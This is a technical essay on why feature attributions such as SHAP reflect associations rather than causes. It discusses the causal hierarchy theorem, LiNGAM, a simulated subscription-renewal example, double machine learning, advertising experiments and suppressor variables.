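These examples might be unusual. Bareinboim and colleagues prove a result about how often such cases occur, called the causal hierarchy theorem. The hierarchy sorts statements about a structural causal model into three layers. Layer 1 contains associations, such as P(B = 1 | A = 1). Layer 2 adds interventions, such as P(B = 1 | do(A = 1)). Layer 3 adds counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened in a case that actually turned out differently, such as whether a patient who took the drug and died would have survived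 without it.

A higher layer "collapses" to a lower one for a given model if every model that agrees with the given model on all statements in the lower layer also agrees with it on all statements in the higher layer. If layer 2 collapsed to layer 1, the distribution would determine the result of every intervention, and one could infer causes from correlations alone.

The theorem applies to models with finitely many observed variables, each with finitely many possible values, and no causal loops. Unlike the structural causal models described so far, these may have noise terms that depend on one another, which allows for hidden common causes. Bareinboim and colleagues treat two models as the same if they agree on all three layers, and represent each class of equivalent models as a point in a finite-dimensional space. According to the theorem, the points at which any layer collapses to a lower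 one form a set of measure zero.

The layers "almost always" stay distinct in the sense that the causal models where a layer collapses have measure zero, so a model drawn from any smooth distribution over this space has probability zero of being one of them. Such models are still possible, just as 0.5 is a possible value for a number drawn at random between 0 and 1, although the probability of drawing exactly 0.5 is zero.

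The exceptions all involve layer 3. Suppose X is a fair coin flip and Y always equals X because X determines it. Experiments would show that setting X sets Y to the same value. This also settles what would have happened in each individual case, so layer 3 collapses to layer 2. Layer 2 never collapses to layer 1. Bareinboim and colleagues show that for every model there is another with the same distribution but different effects of interventions. If the variables in the original model influence one another, a hidden variable produces all the associations in the second model. If they don't, the second model adds an influence that doesn't change the distribution, as in the example of the independent treatment.

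So the qualification "almost always" isn't needed for the step from distributions to interventions. But the theorem guarantees only that rival models disagree about some intervention, not every one, and it counts every model in the class as a rival, however implausible. Bareinboim and colleagues stress that it is not a general impossibility result for causal inference, since assumptions can exclude rivals. With a suitable causal graph, for example, an analyst may be able to compute an effect by adjusting for confounders. The theorem does rule out getting the effect without any such assumption, and on this point they quote the philosopher Nancy Cartwright: "no causes-in, no causes-out".

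### Explanations that depend only on the distribution

Observational Shapley values of the best predictor satisfy the first premise, because both the predictor and the averages over missing features come from the distribution. Conditional partial dependence plots and the measures of dependence that Fryer and colleagues used also satisfy it. Even interventional Shapley values satisfy it when applied to the best predictor, because they fill in missing features from the population, whose distribution is the same under every rival causal model.

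In *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions*, Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025) trained two classifiers to recognise handwritten digits in coloured images where colour and digit were strongly correlated. One classifier received the coloured images and the other received greyscale copies. Only the first could respond to a change of colour, but the observational Shapley values were identical for both. The researchers knew which classifier used colour because they had built both, an advantage nobody has with income and default.

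The counterfactual Shapley values that Lee and colleagues propose did separate the classifiers. These values describe effects in a causal model, not only associations in a distribution, so they do not satisfy the premise. They also require more information. In the digit experiment, Lee and colleagues used data from interventions to bound them.

Ordinary attribution software has no such additional information. *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, a page in SHAP's documentation, warns that making correlations transparent does not make them causal.

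### Why the best predictor uses more than causes

The best predictor of an outcome need not rely mainly on its causes, even though they produce the outcome.

In the earlier example, a hospital admits only people with at least one of two independent diseases. The best model for predicting the first disease from admission and the second disease uses both features, although neither affects the first disease. Admission is an effect of the first disease, and it helps prediction because nobody outside the hospital has that disease, while 53% of patients do. The second disease helps because patients who have it are much less likely to have the first. Discharging a patient or curing her second disease would not change whether she has the first.

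A Markov blanket of an outcome is a set of features such that, once we know them, the remaining features don't improve our prediction of the outcome. A Markov boundary is a blanket from which no feature can be dropped. Ma and Tourani (2020), in *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation*, use the known result that, if the distribution is faithful to the causal graph, the boundary consists of the outcome's direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. Faithfulness means that every independence in the distribution follows from the graph, and none is due to a coincidence such as two causal influences that exactly cancel out.

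The Markov boundary is also the smallest set of features needed to predict the target as well as possible. But researchers have to estimate it from data, and according to *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary*, models restricted to the estimated boundary rarely beat models that use all features.

Ma and Tourani asked whether Shapley values give more credit to causes than to other features. They defined the value of a set of features as its predictive performance and used two constructed examples to show that causes do not always get more credit.

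In one example, three independent causes with variance 4 determine the outcome, and the same causes determine another variable, Z:

Y := X₁ + X₂ + X₃ + noise

Z := X₁ + X₂ + X₃ + separate noise

Both noise terms also have variance 4. Z neither affects Y nor is affected by it. Ma and Tourani measured performance by R², the share of the outcome's variance that a linear regression explains. Z explains 0.5625 of the variance if it is the first feature added. It adds 0.333 if one cause is already included, 0.125 if two are, and nothing if all three are. Z's average contribution is therefore 0.255, compared with 0.165 for each true cause.

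Z gets more credit because it combines information about all three causes. But changing Z does not affect Y, whereas raising X₁ by one unit raises Y by one unit.

Their other example has a distant cause with four equally likely values, which acts on the outcome only through two yes-or-no variables, the direct causes. The outcome depends mainly on whether these two are equal, so knowing just one of them raises the accuracy of the best guess from 50% to only 52.5%. Knowing the distant cause raises it to about 82%. The distant cause gets a Shapley value of 0.219, more than the two direct causes combined (0.090 each). The distant cause does affect the outcome, so here the score is misleading about which causes are direct. Someone who kept only the highest-scoring feature would also predict less accurately than someone who kept the two direct causes.

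These proofs show that such cases exist, but Ma and Tourani leave open how common they are in real data. They also found that, in a faithful network, a feature contributes something to every possible set of other features exactly when it is a direct cause or a direct effect of the outcome. A single zero contribution therefore rules out a direct link. Averaging the contributions into a Shapley value loses this information, and even the separate contributions can't distinguish a direct cause from a direct effect.

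*Markov-Boundary Consistent Feature Attribution* proposes a method that accounts for causal structure, partly because existing methods can give significant importance to features outside the Markov boundary, such as Z. But a method that credited only features inside the boundary could still credit some that are not causes, such as admission and the second disease in the hospital example.

### Recovering causal direction from data

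The main challenge to the premise that different causal models can share a distribution comes from causal discovery, which tries to infer causal graphs from data. Many of its methods look for conditional independences. In the chain X → Z → Y, X and Y are associated but become independent once we know Z. In the collider X → Z ← Y, they are independent but become associated once we know Z. An analyst can therefore distinguish these two graphs from observational data if the distribution is faithful to the graph and there are no hidden common causes.

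She can't use the same method to distinguish the chain from its reverse, X ← Z ← Y, because both imply the same independences. Graphs that imply exactly the same independences form a Markov equivalence class. Bareinboim and colleagues give an example in which each yes-or-no variable copies the previous one with some chance of error. With a 10% error rate at each link, P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is 0.82 in the forward chain and 0.5 in the reverse chain, although both generate the same distribution.

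With only two associated variables, there are no independences to use, so methods for determining which way the arrow between them points need assumptions about the form of the equations. A well-known method is LiNGAM (linear non-Gaussian acyclic model), which Shohei Shimizu and colleagues introduced in 2006. Its assumptions are that each variable is a linear function of its causes plus noise, that the noise terms are independent and do not follow the normal (Gaussian) distribution, and that the arrows form no loops.

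Here is how it works in a simple case. Let x be 1 or −1 with equal probability, let e be independent noise that is also 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let y := x + e. An analyst who sees only x and y fits a straight line in each direction:

- Predicting y from x gives the line y = x. The errors are the noise e, which is 1 or −1 equally often whatever the value of x.
- Predicting x from y gives the line x = y/2. If y is 2 or −2, the line is exactly right. If y is 0, x is either 1 or −1, so the line is always wrong by 1.

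The size of the errors in the second regression depends on y, so the errors are not independent of y, even though they are uncorrelated with it. A linear model in which y causes x, with independent noise, could not produce this pattern. An analyst who assumes that one variable causes the other in a linear model with independent noise can therefore conclude that x causes y.

This would fail if x and e were both normally distributed with variance 1. The errors from predicting x from y would still be uncorrelated with y, and for jointly normal variables this implies independence. One could then generate the same distribution in reverse by drawing y from a normal distribution with variance 2 and setting x := y/2 plus independent normal noise with variance 1/2. A theorem by Darmois and Skitovich implies that this is the only exception in the two-variable linear case. If x affects y and at least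 one of x and e is not normal, the errors from predicting x from y depend on y.

Assuming independent noise also means assuming that there is no hidden common cause, which is harder to defend. Suppose a hidden variable h is 1 or −1 with equal probability, with x := h and y := h + e. The distribution of x and y is the same as before, so LiNGAM again returns a model in which x causes y and raising x by one unit raises y by one unit. But changing x would not change y. The budgeting app example used the same construction to replace the app's effect with an effect of H. No method can detect a hidden cause that leaves the distribution unchanged, but some hidden causes leave signs in the data, for instance when the errors depend on the predictor in both directions, and later versions of LiNGAM allow for some of them under further assumptions.

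Assumptions about form do not always help either. In the budgeting example, the joint distribution stays the same if we swap A and B, so a method that treats the two variables alike gives no basis for choosing either causal direction.

The distribution can determine the causal direction if we consider only a restricted class of models. In LiNGAM, which assumes linear models with independent non-normal noise, each distribution of x and y fits only one direction. The inference depends on this restriction, which has to come from something other than the distribution.

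A feature attribution also doesn't contain the causal direction that LiNGAM finds. The best predictor of x from y is y/2 whether x and e are normal or take only the values 1 and −1. The attribution is therefore the same for any value of y that both cases allow, although the direction can be identified only in the second case. The evidence for the direction is in how the prediction errors vary with y, which an attribution of the average prediction leaves out.

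### Whether every explanation needs the true causal model

Karimi draws a much stronger conclusion from the gap between associations and causes, arguing that explainable AI is "causality in disguise". Researchers disagree about which explanation methods are right, and many blame the lack of a ground truth, a standard for testing whether the methods are correct. Karimi argues that a ground truth does exist and that it is the true causal model of the system being explained.

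The argument depends on two theorems about six questions. The first two are what explains the data's distribution and what underlying factors generate the data. The next two are how a model turns inputs into outputs and how its internal mechanisms work. The last two are why the model made a particular decision and why it would have decided differently on another input. An answer is "accurate and complete" if it exactly matches what the true structural causal model implies.

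The sufficiency theorem states that full access to the true model is enough to answer all six questions, assuming the model has no loops or unmeasured confounders and its noise variables are well defined. The necessity theorem states that any model that differs from the true one, in an equation or in the distribution of its noise, gives a wrong answer to at least one of the six. It also assumes that any two different models in the class under consideration give different answers to at least one of the questions.

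Given that assumption, the necessity theorem follows almost immediately. A wrong model must differ from the true one on some question, and its answer to that question is incorrect by definition. Karimi denies that this is a tautology and compares the true causal model to the best possible classifier, which researchers rarely have but which defines what they are trying to approximate. The comparison is fair as a description of an ideal, but it does not show that someone with a more limited question needs the complete causal model.

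The necessity theorem is about the six questions together, but a person usually asks only one. If she asks how much more often app users pay on time than customers in general, the correct answer is 30 percentage points. All three programs imply this answer, so she would be right even if she believed the wrong program. The ground truth for this answer is the data-generating distribution, and she can check the answer against new customers without knowing why any of them pay.

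Karimi's own appendix supports this reply by noting that Markov-equivalent models share the same observational distribution, so the two questions about data cannot separate them. Bareinboim and colleagues likewise conclude that answering a question in one layer requires knowledge from that layer or a higher one, so knowledge of associations is enough to answer questions about associations. In *Causal Inference*, Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) say that causal inference requires assumptions beyond those needed for purely associational analysis.

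Part of the disagreement comes from the word "explain". Explaining a distribution can mean describing which features are associated with the outcome, which requires no causal model, or accounting for how the distribution arose, which does. Karimi's question about the factors that generate the data is of the second kind, even though the appendix groups it with the observational questions. The programs in which A causes B and B causes A are Markov equivalent, but they imply opposite answers to that question.

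In practice the two positions are closer than the theorems suggest. Karimi accepts that explanations based on correlation may suffice for finding patterns, biases or anomalies, and that the causal knowledge someone needs depends on their purpose. Karimi also acknowledges that discovering the true model is very hard, because methods usually assume faithfulness and no hidden common causes, and the number of samples they need can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

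Karimi's argument is strongest when circumstances change. When one part of a system changes, causal mechanisms often stay the same, but associations may not. Suppose the shop installs the budgeting app on every customer's phone. If the app causes people to pay on time, 80% of its users will still do so. If instead app users paid on time only because careful people were more likely to install it, the figure will fall to 50%, even though the explanation correctly described the earlier customers.

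## What makes a correlation spurious, and how it enters an explanation

If careful people install a budgeting app and also pay their bills on time, most researchers would call the correlation between the app and payment spurious, but they might mean different things. One might mean that the app doesn't cause anyone to pay. Another might mean that app users would no longer be especially likely to pay on time if every phone came with the app. Both are right about this example, but they would disagree about others, and they would need different evidence to find out whether a correlation is spurious.

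### Senses of the word

*The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) studies how researchers use the term "spurious correlation". Bell and Wang searched for papers on spurious correlations and shortcuts, drew 200 of the 713 results at random, kept the 49 that were relevant, and added 16 frequently cited works. Both read and coded all 65 papers before agreeing on a shared set of themes.

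In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it isn't causal, whether it arose by chance or through a third variable. I separate these two cases because a chance correlation exists in the sample but not in the distribution, so it will disappear with more data. A correlation due to a common cause will remain, and more data will only let us estimate it more precisely.

Bell and Wang found that machine-learning researchers usually judge a correlation by other standards: whether it is relevant to the task, whether it generalises to new data, whether a human would use it, and whether using it does harm. With relevance and human-likeness combined, this gives five senses:

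| Sense | A correlation is spurious if it | What could settle the question |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | appears in the sample but not in the distribution | more data from the same distribution |
| Non-causal | does not reflect an effect of the feature on the outcome | an experiment, or assumptions about causes |
| Unstable | changes or disappears in other settings | data from those settings |
| Irrelevant | involves something people don't consider part of the task | a decision about what the task is |
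| Harmful | leads to unfair or damaging decisions | a judgement about the consequences |

Some of these standards are vaguer than they look. No correlation holds in every possible distribution, so researchers who require correlations to generalise have to specify in which distributions they should hold. Bell and Wang found that few do. Human-likeness is an odd requirement for a system meant to outperform people. Researchers who require it also assume that we know which cues people use, although visual perception differs between societies.

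Other recent papers define spurious correlation in very different ways. *Probing the Probes* (2025), which studies how networks represent concepts, calls a feature spurious if it predicts a concept without being causally necessary for it. *Causal Time Series Generation via Diffusion Models* (2025) looks for instability, comparing the training, validation and test portions of a dataset as if they were different environments. In one dataset, the association between velocity and the target changed sign between portions. *UNMASK* (2026), which looks for shortcuts in text classifiers, starts from a much looser definition, in which an attribute a is spuriously correlated with a label y whenever P(Y = y | A = a) differs from P(Y = y). By that definition, exercise is spuriously correlated with heart disease even in a population where exercise prevents it. The definition may be harmless as a way to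 list candidates, which *UNMASK* then tests for their influence on the classifier, but it doesn't separate causal associations from non-causal ones.

### A stable correlation that is not causal

Bell and Wang's clearest example of a correlation that is spurious in one sense but not in another involves the moon. Its phase affects both the tides and the brightness of the night. The brightest nights (full moon) and the darkest (new moon) both come with large tides, so someone who measured only the light could predict the tides fairly well. But lighting the beach with floodlights would not change the tides. The correlation is therefore spurious in the causal sense, but stable and useful for prediction.

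A causal relationship can also be unstable. If a budgeting app's reminders help only forgetful people, the app will have a large effect in a shop with many forgetful customers and a small one in a shop with few. A researcher who treats differences between shops as a sign of a spurious correlation might dismiss a real effect.

Whether a correlation is harmful is a separate question from whether it is spurious. Some minority groups receive a lot of online abuse, so posts that mention them are more often toxic. A filter that uses this correlation will also flag neutral uses of words like "gay" or "lesbian". Bell and Wang call the correlation non-spurious because it is true and stable, even though mentioning a group doesn't make a post abusive. They seem to have switched here from the causal sense of "spurious" they started with to the stability sense.

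Below, "spurious" means non-causal, because that is the sense that matters to a lender or doctor who wants to change an outcome.

### A simulation of subscription renewals

Eleanor Dillon, Jacob LaRiviere, Scott Lundberg, Jonathan Roth and Vasilis Syrgkanis of Microsoft wrote the page in SHAP's documentation that warns against reading attributions as causes. Their main example is an invented company that wants to predict which customers will renew a subscription. They wrote the program that simulates the customers, so they know the true effect of every feature.

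The company records eight features: sales calls, interactions with the customer, the state of the regional economy, the time since the last product upgrade, the discount offered, monthly usage, advertising spending on the customer, and the number of bugs the customer reported. It does not record how much the customer needs the product or how many bugs she ran into. The causal graph has these arrows:

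- Product need (hidden) affects renewal, discount, monthly usage and bugs reported.
- Monthly usage affects renewal, ad spend and bugs faced.
- Bugs faced (hidden) affects renewal and bugs reported.
- Last upgrade affects renewal and ad spend.
- Sales calls affect renewal, interactions and product need.
- Interactions, discount and the economy affect renewal.

No arrow leaves ad spend or bugs reported, so changing either would not affect renewal.

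The program computes each customer's log odds of renewal, ln(p/(1 − p)) where p is the probability of renewal, as a weighted sum. A one-unit increase in product need, about one standard deviation, adds 1.26. Raising the discount from zero to 50%, the upper limit in the simulation, adds only 0.175. Each bug a customer faces subtracts 0.0175.

Dillon and colleagues generated 10,000 customers, trained an XGBoost model on the eight recorded features, and compared the model's SHAP values with the true effects. To find a feature's true effect, they intervened on it in the program, fixing it at a series of values and recording the average renewal rate for each.

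Their code gives the SHAP software no background data. According to SHAP's reference page, the software then follows the model's trees and weights each branch by how many training cases went down it. The resulting values are not exactly observational or interventional, but a feature on which no tree splits still gets a value of zero.

| Feature | Pattern in the SHAP values | True effect on renewal |
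|---|---|---|
| Bugs reported | more reports, higher prediction | none |
| Discount | larger discount, lower prediction | slightly positive |
| Ad spend | more spending, higher prediction | none |
| Economy | better economy, higher prediction | positive, close to the SHAP pattern |

Discount, ad spend and bugs reported were also the three most important features in the model. A manager who worked through the features in order of importance would start with one whose effect has the opposite sign, then move on to two that have no effect.

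The finance department could still use the model to forecast revenue, since customers who report more bugs renew more often. But the model can mislead a second team that uses it to decide how to keep customers. Dillon and colleagues imagine the team telling the chief of engineering to introduce new bugs, which would mistake the correlation for a causal effect.

### How product need reverses the sign of the discount

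The program's equations show why the discount looks harmful. Each discount is the sum of two parts, both between 0 and 25 percentage points. One part is random, and the other is larger for customers who need the product less, because the sales force tries harder to keep them. So a customer with a discount above 40% must have a product need below −0.4, and one with a discount below 10% must have a need above 0.4.

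That gap in need lowers the log odds of renewal by at least 1, whereas 30 additional points of discount raise them by about 0.1. The model has no data on need, so it learns that customers with large discounts tend to leave, which is true of these customers.

Bug reports work in a similar way. A customer with average need reports about half the bugs she faces, and one with a need of 2 reports almost 90%. Heavy users also run into more bugs. Many reports are therefore a sign that a customer uses the product and cares about it, and that use and care easily outweigh the small harm the bugs do.

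The estimated effect of the economy is about right because the economy is independent of the other recorded features and of product need. The explanation therefore can't attribute the economy's effect to another feature or a hidden factor's effect to the economy.

### Errors that would survive a perfect model

Dillon and colleagues distinguish hidden confounding, which affects discount and bugs reported, from observed confounding, which affects ad spend because the company has recorded both of its causes. They leave implicit another difference that matters for explanations of data, which is whether the misleading feature would still be in the best predictor if the company had unlimited data and knew that predictor exactly.

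The association between bugs reported and renewal would remain with a better algorithm or a larger sample, which would only estimate it more accurately. The company doesn't measure product need, and bug reports provide information about it that the other seven features don't, so the best predictor has to use them. If the company started measuring need, reports would become a weak sign of bugs faced, and their association with renewal, given the other features, would turn slightly negative. It would disappear only if the company also measured bugs faced.

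Ad spend would not have to be there. The program sets it to monthly usage times a random factor between 0.90 and 0.99, plus 1 if the last upgrade was less than 2 time units ago, plus another 1 if it was less than 1 unit ago. The random factor has nothing to do with the customer. For anyone who knows usage and last upgrade, ad spend therefore adds nothing:

E[renewal | all eight features] = E[renewal | the seven without ad spend].

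The XGBoost model used ad spend anyway. Dillon and colleagues attribute this to regularisation, which favours simpler models to avoid overfitting. Ad spend summarises two real causes in a single number, so with limited data a simple model can predict well by using it instead of them.

More data might not remove a spurious correlation. Ad spend is above 1 exactly when the last upgrade was less than 2 units ago, so splitting a tree on ad spend at 1 gives the same two groups of customers as splitting it on last upgrade at 2. No sample from this distribution could favour one split over the other. But the distribution doesn't require a model to use ad spend, since another algorithm could predict equally well without it.

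The choice of Shapley value therefore matters for ad spend. If the best predictor is written without ad spend, only the observational Shapley value can give it credit. Someone who knows only that a customer's ad spend is 2.5 can work out that her last upgrade was very recent and that her usage is between 0.50 and 0.56. Recent upgrades raise renewal, so ad spend gets credit, even though the company could stop advertising to this customer without losing her.

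*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) argues against using the observational version when features are correlated, because it shows causal effects that do not exist. This is a good reason not to read the values as effects, but they can still describe the distribution. Switching versions would not stop bugs reported from getting credit, because the best predictor uses that feature.

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, distinguish real associations, including those due to confounding, from cases where a feature looks important but isn't associated with the outcome. Ad spend and bugs reported are both really associated with renewal. Afroogh and colleagues accept attributions as, at best, hints for forming hypotheses. In the renewal example, the three strongest hints would all have misled the company.

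SHAP can also group features by how much their information about the outcome overlaps. In the simulation, this grouping puts ad spend close to usage and last upgrade, which is a useful warning. But discount and bugs reported look fairly independent of the other recorded features, as does the economy. The plot can't show that discount depends on product need, because product need isn't in the data. To learn that discount differs from the economy in this way, the company would have to ask its sales staff how they set discounts.

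### Double machine learning

For observed confounding, Dillon and colleagues recommend double machine learning, a method for estimating the effect of one feature while using flexible models to account for the others. Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016), in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters*, introduced it with this model:

Y = θD + g(X) + U

D = m(X) + V.

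Y is the outcome, D is the feature of interest, and X is the set of control features. The functions g and m can have any shape. U and V are noise terms. U averages zero for any values of X and D, and V averages zero for any value of X. The aim is to estimate θ, the change in Y for each additional unit of D.

Averaging the first equation over all cases with the same X gives E[Y | X] = θm(X) + g(X). Subtracting this from the original equation removes g:

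Y − E[Y | X] = θV + U.

The left side is the part of the outcome that the controls can't predict, and V is the part of D that they can't predict. So θ is the slope of a straight line through one set of leftovers plotted against the other. *Estimating Causal Effects with Double Machine Learning* (2024) describes the procedure in steps, which for ad spend would be:

1. Divide the customers into several groups and set one group aside.
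2. Using the other groups, train one model to predict ad spend from the controls and another to predict renewal from the same controls.
3. For each customer in the group set aside, subtract the predicted ad spend from the actual ad spend, and the predicted renewal from the actual renewal.
4. Fit a straight line that predicts the renewal leftovers from the ad spend leftovers, and record its slope.
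5. Repeat with each of the other groups set aside in turn, and average the slopes.

Chernozhukov and colleagues show that using only one model biases the estimate of θ. If an analyst estimates g, subtracts it from Y, and regresses what remains on D, the systematic error that regularisation introduces into the estimate of g carries over into the estimate of θ. With two models, the corresponding error depends on the product of the two models' errors, which is much smaller than either.

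As a rough illustration, suppose each model's error shrinks in proportion to n^(−0.3), where n is the number of cases. With 10,000 cases, each error is about 0.06, several times the ordinary sampling error of 1/√n = 0.01. The product of two such errors is about 0.004, which is below the sampling error. In a simulation with random forests, another method that combines decision trees, Chernozhukov and colleagues found that the simple approach was badly biased, while the two-model estimates centred close to the true value.

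A separate problem is that a flexible model can partly memorise the noise in the outcomes it was trained on, which makes the leftovers for those cases too small and distorts the slope. Setting a group of customers aside during training, and predicting only for them, avoids this.

### Ad spend, discount and the choice of controls

Dillon and colleagues used double machine learning to estimate the effect of ad spend on renewal, with the other seven recorded features as controls. They found no evidence of an effect, with a p-value of 0.85. If ad spend had no effect, about 85% of samples would give an estimate at least this far from zero.

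This is the right answer, but a high p-value can also mean that the data contain little information. If both models predicted perfectly, the only variation left in ad spend would come from the random factor. This remaining variation would have a standard deviation of about 0.014 under the program's equations, compared with about 0.5 for ad spend itself. A sample of 10,000 customers could not measure the effect of such small differences precisely. The result therefore removes a reason to believe in the effect, but we know the effect is exactly zero only because we can read the program.

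The same method, with the corresponding controls, estimated that discounts have a large negative effect on renewal, although the true effect is slightly positive. The method assumes that the part of the discount the controls can't predict is unrelated to anything else that influences renewal. But the controls measure product need only imperfectly, so low need still raises the unpredicted part of the discount and lowers the unpredicted part of renewal. In the notation above, U no longer averages zero for every value of D. The software still returns an estimate, and its output doesn't show that the assumption has failed.

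Chernozhukov and colleagues state that θ is the effect of D only if, given the controls, D is unrelated to the other causes of the outcome. Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2025) write in *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* that the method can't replace careful reasoning about such assumptions. Even when the assumptions hold, the method has practical weaknesses. When Ahrens and colleagues re-estimated how the pay offered for tasks on an online labour market affects the time it takes to fill them, the estimates varied enough between reasonable choices of learning algorithm to change the economic conclusion.

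Analysts also have to decide what to control for. In the simulation, each sales call adds 0.035 to the log odds of renewal directly, 0.105 through an additional interaction with the customer, and 0.126 by increasing product need. The XGBoost model includes customer interactions as an input and attributes much of the calls' effect to them, so its SHAP values understate the effect of a call. Controlling for interactions in double machine learning would also remove the part of the effect that passes through them. When Dillon and colleagues trained a model on sales calls alone, the SHAP values came closer to the true effect.

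They advise an analyst who can't tell whether a variable is a confounder or a mediator to control for it, because controlling for a mediator tends to hide a real effect, while failing to control for a confounder tends to create a false one. This is sensible if the variable might be a mediator, but not if it might be a collider, because controlling for a collider can also create a false effect.

### Hidden confounding in real advertising data

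In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) tested whether companies can overcome hidden confounding by recording more features. They used 663 advertising experiments at Facebook, with about 7.9 billion observations and more than 5,000 features per user.

In each experiment, Facebook had withheld the ads from a random control group, so the researchers had a reliable estimate of the ads' effect. To imitate an ordinary campaign without a control group, they then took only the users who were eligible to see the ads. They compared those who had seen one with those who had not, using double machine learning to adjust for differences between the two groups.

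The adjusted comparisons overstated the effect of the ads. In the median experiment, the ads raised outcomes late in the buying process, such as purchases, by 5%, but the median estimate from double machine learning was 24%. For early outcomes, such as page views, the figures were 29% and 83%. An older method that matches similar users overstated the effect even more, with estimates of 64% for late outcomes and 173% for early ones.

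There were billions of observations, so the failure is unlikely to be due to having too few. Facebook chooses who sees an ad through auctions that depend on information about each user at that moment, and it does not store much of that information for later analysis. The information has the same role as product need in the simulation. Gordon and colleagues therefore call the failure more of a "data problem" than a "model problem".

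### What an experiment would add

The renewal company could learn the effect of its discounts by assigning them at random. Random assignment would replace the sales force's rule and so remove the arrow from product need to discount. Customers with large and small discounts would then have the same average need, so the company could estimate the effect by comparing their renewal rates, even without a record of need.

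The experiment would need several thousand customers in each group to detect the difference reliably, because in the simulation's equations a 50% discount raises the renewal rate by only about three percentage points compared with no discount. If the company couldn't assign discounts at random, it might find partial randomness elsewhere. Dillon and colleagues mention random nudges, such as an email that encourages some customers to try a feature, and sharp cut-offs in who qualifies for an offer.

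An experiment on discounts would not reveal the effect of bugs. To measure that, a company could fix the bugs for a random half of its customers. In the simulation, removing every bug would raise the renewal rate by about 0.3 percentage points, and detecting an effect that small would take hundreds of thousands of customers in each group.

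## Features that look important but are unrelated to the outcome

In the renewal simulation, the most misleading features were at least associated with the outcome. But the best predictor can also use a feature that has no association with the outcome, causal or otherwise. Statisticians call this kind of feature a suppressor because it improves predictions by removing noise from another feature.

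### How an unrelated feature improves a prediction

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give an example with two features. The outcome Y is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the features are

X₁ = Y + H₁

X₂ = H₂.

H₁ and H₂ are normally distributed noise with mean 0, standard deviations s₁ and s₂, and correlation c. Both are independent of Y, so X₂ alone provides no information about the outcome.

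To guess Y from X₁, we would like to know H₁ and subtract it. X₂ helps because it is correlated with H₁. For normal variables, the expected value of H₁ given X₂ is (c·s₁/s₂)X₂, and subtracting this estimate from X₁ gives

X₁ − (c·s₁/s₂)X₂ = Y + R,

where R is the part of H₁ that X₂ can't predict. R is independent of X₂, so X₂ adds nothing once we know this difference. The best rule is therefore to guess 1 if the difference is positive and −1 if it is negative. If X₁ has a weight of 1, X₂ has a weight of −c·s₁/s₂.

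Haufe and colleagues plot data with noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5, so s₁/s₂ is about 1.265. With c = 0.8, the weight of X₂ is −1.01. X₂, which is unrelated to the outcome, therefore gets a slightly larger weight in absolute value than X₁, which contains all the information about the outcome.

A rule based on X₂ alone would be right half the time, and one based on X₁ alone would be right 87% of the time. The rule that uses both is right 97% of the time, so the model's use of X₂ isn't an error.

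We can't tell from the weights alone that X₂ is a suppressor. If the two features had independent noise and were both associated with Y, weights of 1 and −1.01 could mean that each feature contributes its own information about Y. To know which is the case, we need the distribution of the data as well as the model.

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) give a medical example in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*. Suppose a disease is equally common in men and women, and doctors diagnose it from a marker whose normal level differs between the sexes. A good model will subtract the normal level for the patient's sex, so sex will influence its predictions. A clinician who sees this influence might conclude that the disease is more common in one sex. Haufe and colleagues give a similar example in which normal blood pressure depends on age, and a disease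 is related to blood pressure but not to age.

### The statistical association property

Haufe and colleagues think that an explanation should not give importance to such features. They use a criterion called the statistical association property, which a method satisfies if a feature receives non-zero importance only when it is statistically associated with the outcome:

importance of Xⱼ ≠ 0 ⇒ Xⱼ and Y are not independent.

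The property doesn't require a method to mark every associated feature as important, so a method may ignore one that the model doesn't use. The property is also only a minimum requirement. A method could meet it and still mark "bugs reported" as important, because that feature is associated with renewal, although changing it has no effect.

In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived what many popular methods return for the best predictor in the two-feature problem. The table gives their results for the numbers above, with X₁ − 1.01X₂ as the model's output:

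| Method | What it returns for X₂ |
|---|---|
| Gradient of the model | −1.01 |
| LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one case | a weight proportional to −1.01 |
| Partial dependence plot | a line with slope −1.01 |
| Interventional Shapley value | −1.01 times the value of X₂ |
| Observational Shapley value | usually not zero |
| Permutation importance | a loss of accuracy when X₂ is shuffled |
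| Counterfactual explanation, the smallest change that flips the decision | a change to X₂ as well as X₁ |
| Conditional partial dependence plot | a flat line at 0 |
| FIRM, the standard deviation of that conditional plot | 0 |
| Pattern, the covariance between a feature and the model's output | 0 |

The last three methods satisfy the property here because they use the data to relate the model's output to one feature at a time. When X₂ rises by one unit, X₁ rises by 1.01 on average, and the two changes cancel in the output.

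Observational Shapley values also use the data and are supposed to be true to it, but they still give credit to the suppressor, X₂. Suppose X₁ = 1 and X₂ = −1, for which the model's output is 2.01 and the baseline is 0. If we know only X₂, the expected output is still 0. If we know only X₁, it is 0.90. X₂ therefore adds nothing when it comes first and 1.11 when it comes second, for an average of 0.55. The interventional version would give X₂ 1.01, so the observational version reduces its credit by almost half.

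Another value function can give a different answer. Wilming and colleagues also tried R², the share of the outcome's variance that a linear model explains. With standardised features, R² is the sum of each feature's weight times its correlation with the outcome, and a suppressor's correlation is zero. The suppressor therefore gets no credit if an analyst calculates every v(S) from the full model's weights, but it does get credit if she fits a new model for each set of features. In this example, adding X₂ to X₁ raises R² from 0.56 to 0.78, and X₂ receives half the increase.

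Keeping only the top-ranked features wouldn't solve the problem either. Wilming and colleagues note that a suppressor can have more than twice the weight of the informative feature.

Common tests of explanations would also miss the error. In a faithfulness test, researchers remove or scramble the features that an explanation ranks highly and check whether the model gets worse. Shuffling X₂ lowers the best rule's accuracy from 97% to 81%. That is below the 87% that X₁ achieves alone, because the rule now subtracts another case's noise estimate. An explanation that ranks X₂ highly would therefore pass.

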